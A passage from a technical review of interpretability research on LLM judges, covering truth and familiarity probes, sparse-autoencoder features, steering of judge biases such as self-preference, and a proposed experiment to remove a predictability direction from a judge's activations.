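Here α sets the strength of the push. For example, in two dimensions, x = (3, 1) has a component of 2.6 along d = (0.6, 0.8). Removal changes x to (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along d, and leaves the part of x at right angles to d unchanged. If the judge also represents quality partly along d, removal deletes some of the quality information too.

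Single entries in an activation vector usually respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features, chosen from many thousands. Its training penalizes both errors in reconstructing the vector and the use of many features at once. Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can steer the model with it or remove it.

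Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, point out that an intervention can change a judge's verdict without proving that the judge used the targeted property to reach its original one. A strong intervention can change the verdict through a mechanism that ordinary text never triggers. Removing a signal comes closer to testing whether the judge uses it. If verdicts on ordinary text then change, the judge was probably relying on that signal or on something else removed with it.

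### Recognizing a name

The clearest internal signal of familiarity is for names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

They then searched for features that were active on one group of names but not the other. Each feature's score was the difference between the two rates, so one active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find general signals, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name and excluded any that were often active on random text. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men", and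 another on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

These features also affected the chat versions of the models, which sometimes decline to answer questions about unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues steered the smaller model with the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of 100 such questions. Because the steering intervention was about twice as large as the activations, they ran the same test with ten random features as a control. They also removed the unknown-name direction from the model's weights, which made refusals much rarer, a result that is harder to attribute to the size of the intervention. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

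The signal seems to work partly by controlling access to facts. Later layers retrieve facts about a name by drawing on its last token. Steering with the unknown-name feature made them draw less on that token, even when the name was well known.

A model judge could use such a signal to give a lower score to an answer that mentions an obscure chemist, but Ferrando and colleagues did not test judging or measure perplexity. Recognizing a name is also different from predicting it. A model may recognize "Michael Jordan" at the end of a soup recipe even though the name is very unlikely there, and it can predict an invented name once a story has used it ten times.

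The study is still relevant to model judges because features from autoencoders trained on the base model controlled refusals in the chat model. Later training apparently repurposed an existing signal. Preference training could do the same with a signal for predictable text.

### Truth and likelihood

True statements are often more predictable than false ones, so a probe that seems to detect truth may only detect likelihood. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to separate the two in Llama 2 models. They used simple statements, for example about which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means, and the negations of these statements.

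Negation reverses the usual relationship between truth and probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Under the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.95 for the plain translation statements and −0.89 for the negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset of 10,000 texts that make no factual claims and end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on these texts could identify true translation statements, but it did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements generalized much better in the larger models. Those models therefore represented something about truth beyond how plausible the text was.

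The interventions gave a less tidy result. Marks and Tegmark showed a model two translation statements labeled true or false, followed by a third statement to label. They shifted the activations at the end of the third statement and recorded p(TRUE) − p(FALSE). For a false statement, the effect is

effect = (score after the shift − original score) / (average score of true statements − average score of false statements)

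with the scores averaged over all the false statements. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones. The table shows the effects for directions that Marks and Tegmark found by subtracting averages.

| Texts used to find the direction | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
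|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely nonfactual text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction based only on likely and unlikely text moved the model's verdict on false statements roughly two-thirds of the way to "true". In the 70B model, it had a larger effect than the direction from the city statements. This is the most direct evidence that an internal signal of predictability can make a model's verdict more favorable, although the verdict concerned truth rather than answer quality.

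Marks and Tegmark could not explain why this direction worked so well. They suggested the cause may be the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the translation statements. The direction may also represent more than likelihood, since the 100th most likely token often makes a text ungrammatical or absurd. When they found the direction by logistic regression instead, its effects were only 0.05 to 0.46.

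Repeating the intervention on negated statements would help distinguish between two interpretations of the direction. One such statement, true but improbable, is that the Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". If the direction works as a general signal that familiar text is true, steering toward "likely" should make the model more confident in this statement. If it represents a close association between two words, the same steering should make the model treat "nariz" and "giraffe" as a match and call the statement false.

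### Later tests of truth probes

Later work supports the idea that models represent truth but shows that many probes measure something else. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models and did not test whether the models use them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also tested probes on statements that are neither true nor false. Across 16 models, probes with only two possible answers often confidently classified these statements as true or false. Probes that allowed a third answer did much better. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its own truth probes, built with Marks and Tegmark's method, may detect coherence or likelihood.

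von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this possibility directly with Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They gave each model a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, along with examples of questions answered wrongly. A false answer to the next question then became more probable than the true one. Two other tests set truth against compliance with an instruction and against the stated belief of a character that the model was playing.

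All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests, and many strongly tracked likelihood or compliance. A new probe passed all three. Its training data included elementary facts with answers that conflicted with an instruction, so truth and compliance no longer went together. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate truth from likelihood, but a probe detected it reliably only when its training data separated the two.

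Conversely, a probe for familiarity may find a direction for quality if the predictable texts in its training data are also better written. Removing that direction would make the judge less accurate, and researchers could wrongly conclude from the changed verdicts that they had removed a bias.

### Expert ratings recovered from a judge's activations

How a judge model represents quality determines whether it can lose a familiarity signal and still distinguish good text from bad. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B represent quality. The models scored the 1,600 SummEval news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers recorded the activations just before each score and used sparse autoencoders to break them into features.

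A feature counted as selective if it was active disproportionately often on summaries that experts had rated highly, or on those they had rated poorly. Layer 53, near the end of both models, had between 42 and 87 selective features for each criterion. Randomly shuffling the expert ratings reduced this to about 2 to 6, so chance explains few of the selective features. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, more features were selective for poorly rated summaries than for highly rated ones.

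Haldar and colleagues then trained probes to predict the median expert rating from these features. They used 1,280 summaries for training and the other 320 for testing. The table shows agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, reported score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, reported score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
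| Consistency with the article | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Linguistic fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

Gemma 3 gave the same fluency score as the experts only 13% of the time and Qwen 3.5 only 25%, usually because their scores were lower. Much of this disagreement comes from how the judges used the scale. The SummEval summaries are entirely in lowercase, and the rubric told the judges to mark down capitalization errors and formatting problems, but the median expert rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries.

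Alpha penalizes this kind of disagreement heavily. If experts gave every summary in a large collection a 5 and a judge gave every one a 3, alpha would be about −1, even though the two never disagreed about which summary was better. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 did agree modestly with the experts on how the summaries ranked, with rank correlations of 0.251 and 0.299.

The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on expert ratings, while the judges were given none. A probe could learn that experts ignored the lowercase text and gave mostly 5s. Haldar and colleagues checked this by training a similar model on the five probabilities behind the judge's score. Agreement on fluency rose to 0.380 for Gemma 3 and 0.392 for Qwen 3.5, so learning the experts' scale closed 82% and 71% of the gap, respectively. The remaining advantage of the activations was about 0.2.

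This remaining gap suggests that the activations contain some information about fluency that the scores do not reflect. Simple text statistics, such as sentence length and repetition, could not predict the fluency ratings. But the same 16 summarization systems appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe could gain some accuracy by identifying the system. Haldar and colleagues also did not intervene on the features, so their evidence is correlational.

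None of this measures perplexity, since a lowercase summary can be well formed and still have high perplexity. Linguistic fluency and familiarity could still overlap inside the judge. On the same dataset, Stureborg and colleagues found that summaries with higher expert ratings for fluency had lower average perplexity, so a probe trained to predict those ratings might use a familiarity signal. Researchers could check this by measuring each summary's perplexity under the judge and testing how well the selective features predict it.

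### When a probe beats the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram found a larger gap between activations and verdicts on pairs where the more attractive answer is the worse one. On the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, the verdicts of 50 open judges matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both display orders. Probes on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

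Length explains part of this difference. Choosing the shorter answer was right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark, and a probe can learn that rule. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. Perplexity was not one of the nine features, so predictability could account for some of the remaining accuracy.

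The advantage largely disappeared on benchmarks where length did not predict the human label. It also disappeared on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time, which seems to conflict with Haldar and colleagues' results. The choice of measure may explain some of the difference, because Mukherjee and Sitaram used rank correlation for these tasks. Unlike alpha, rank correlation does not reflect whether a judge's scores are too low overall.

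### Steering a judge toward and away from bias

Other researchers have changed a judge's biases by steering. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied seven biases:

- prestige: a label attributes the answer to a strong or weak model;
- verbosity: the wording becomes slightly longer or shorter;
- bandwagon: a note reports what other reviewers thought;
- authority: the answer gains citations or loses credibility;
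- sentiment: the tone changes;
- refinement: a note describes how carefully the author revised the answer;
- diversity: a note describes the author's social identity.

They applied these changes to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, and seven judges scored the results from 1 to 10. Unfavorable cues lowered scores much more consistently than favorable ones raised them. Adding a note such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score by 1.56 points.

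Xu and colleagues then studied the activations of three open judges. For each bias, they estimated a direction from the differences in activations between the original and altered versions of an answer, using only pairs in which the score had changed by at least two points. They tested steering on three of the unfavorable biases. Adding the direction to the judge's activations for an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activations for an altered answer returned the score close to its original level.

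Random vectors of the same length moved the scores by less than a tenth as much, so the result did not come merely from disturbing the model. When the researchers substituted the direction for a different bias, the effect was less than half that of the correct direction but about three to four times that of a random vector. Each direction therefore seems to contain a part specific to its bias and a part shared with the others, perhaps a general shift toward lower scores. Selecting only pairs with large score changes would tend to strengthen the shared part.

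The same directions helped predict which unfavorable cues would lower a judge's score. On three benchmarks held out of training, a simple predictor that used them reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning it had an 82% chance of rating a randomly chosen case with a lowered score as riskier than one with a fair score. A language model that saw only the text reached about 0.63. This comparison gives the activations an advantage, because the simple predictor had learned from labeled examples and the language model had not. The test also covered only the seven kinds of cue used in training, though the questions were new.

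Xu and colleagues did not include familiarity among their seven biases, and their method does not easily extend to it. For four of the biases, only an added label changes, not the answer. But researchers usually have to change an answer's wording to make it less predictable, which can also change its quality. Xu and colleagues also claim only that their directions are sufficient to control scores, not that judges normally reach biased scores through them.

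### Steering against self-preference

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used steering to reduce a judge's preference for its own text. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its summaries of 1,000 news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. Three other models voted on which summary was better, and the majority counted as the correct answer. The paper used these answers to sort the judge's consistent verdicts into justified choices of its own summary, unjustified ones, and correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary.

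The researchers built steering vectors in two ways. They either averaged the difference in activations between unbiased and biased verdicts or optimized a vector to make the desired verdict more likely. They ran each test with and without labels identifying which summary the judge had written. The table shows how many verdicts each vector reversed.

| Vector | Unjustified choices of own summary | Justified choices of own summary | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
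|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, labels shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimized, labels shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Averaged, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The averaged vectors made the judge switch to GPT-3.5's summary in nearly all the cases where it had chosen its own, whether or not its own deserved to win. An ideal correction would reverse all the unjustified choices and none of the others.

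This could make its verdicts less accurate. Suppose the judge chose its own summary 100 times and was right 60 times. With no labels, the averaged vector would correct about 39 of the 40 mistakes but reverse 52 of the 60 correct choices. The judge would then be right about 47 times instead of 60.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a pattern that no single direction captures. They also note that position bias interfered with the signal, even though they discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the summaries. They did not measure perplexity, so the vectors could have acted on familiarity, on recognition of the judge's own text or on the choice between two answers.

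### Authorship without low perplexity

Familiarity and authorship appear to be separable inside the model. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four models summarize BBC news articles in one or two sentences, then trained probes to distinguish each model's summaries from human ones. They compared the probes with a method that classified a summary as the model's own if its perplexity was low. The table shows AUC as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

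| Model | Perplexity, prompt shown | Perplexity, no prompt | Probe, prompt shown | Probe, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.1 | 52.3 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.4 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2 | 47.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.7 | 32.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With the original prompt in context, each model's own summaries were almost always more predictable to it than the human ones. Without the prompt, perplexity barely distinguished the two for the Llama models, and Ministral's own summaries tended to be less predictable than the human ones. The probes still told them apart almost perfectly, so they must have used something other than average perplexity. They may have been detecting machine-written prose in general rather than a particular model's writing, because this test compared each model only with people.

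Authorship and perplexity are hardest to tell apart when the judge has the source article in its prompt, as judges of summaries normally do. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that judges were more lenient toward code they recognized as their own. A direction found by comparing a judge's own text with other text could represent this recognition rather than familiarity.

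### Removing a familiarity direction

*Who Judges Matters* leaves the causal role of log-probability unresolved. Researchers could test it by finding a direction for predictable text in a judge's activations, removing it, and checking whether the judge stops preferring predictable text but can still tell good text from bad. No published study seems to have done this.

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the closest experiment, though on answer length rather than familiarity. They found a direction for length in each judge's activations and removed it. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference in the opposite direction, while agreement with human labels did not change. A judge can therefore lose at least one surface preference without becoming more or less accurate. Removing a familiarity preference might likewise make verdicts less biased without making them more correct.

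The experiment needs a judge that clearly favors predictable text, or there will be no preference to remove. OLMo-2's base model would be a poor choice because its preference was slight. Researchers would also need the model's weights, so only the developers of the leading commercial judges could run the test on them.

To find the direction, they could collect texts in four groups, with human ratings for quality:

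| | Good text | Bad text |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable to the judge | A | B |
| Surprising to the judge | C | D |

If each letter stands for the average activation vector of its group, the familiarity direction is

d = ½ × [(A − C) + (B − D)]

scaled to length 1. Each subtraction compares texts of similar quality, so differences in quality should largely cancel out. This does not require matched pairs of equally good stories, which Nik Khah and Bahreini struggled to produce. Looping, repetitive text could supply some of group B, and unusual but well-rated human writing some of group C. The groups should also have similar lengths and the same mix of authors. Otherwise, d could represent length or machine authorship.

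Before removing anything, the researchers should check on new texts that d predicts the judge's perplexity when topic, author and quality are held constant. Summaries shown without their articles would be a useful test, since Ardoin and colleagues found that authorship and perplexity diverge in that setting.

The removal should cover many layers, because later layers could rebuild a signal deleted from one. It should also start early enough, because in the judges Mukherjee and Sitaram studied, changing the activations could typically reverse a verdict starting a little over halfway through the network, well before researchers could read the verdict directly from the activations. After the removal, a newly trained probe should be unable to predict perplexity from the edited activations. If it can, the judge may still have access to that information along another direction.

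The researchers would then compare the judge before and after removal on new pairs of texts. They would measure how much its verdicts change with each nat of predictability when the two texts have equal human ratings, and how often it chooses the better text when the two are equally predictable.

| Preference for predictable text | Accuracy on quality | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | The judge relied on a familiarity signal that it did not need |
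| Falls | Falls | Familiarity and quality share the direction, or the removal damaged the judge |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The judge did not use this signal, or another signal replaced it |
| Stays the same | Falls | The direction mainly represented quality |

Removing random directions would show how much damage any edit of this kind causes, but it is a weak control if the activations vary little along those directions. A better control would remove a direction that accounts for as much variation as d but is unrelated to predictability. Removing a length direction would test whether familiarity has an effect of its own. The researchers could also steer the activations both ways along d while keeping the text the same. If the verdict becomes more favorable as the activations move toward "predictable", differences in the text's quality cannot explain the change.
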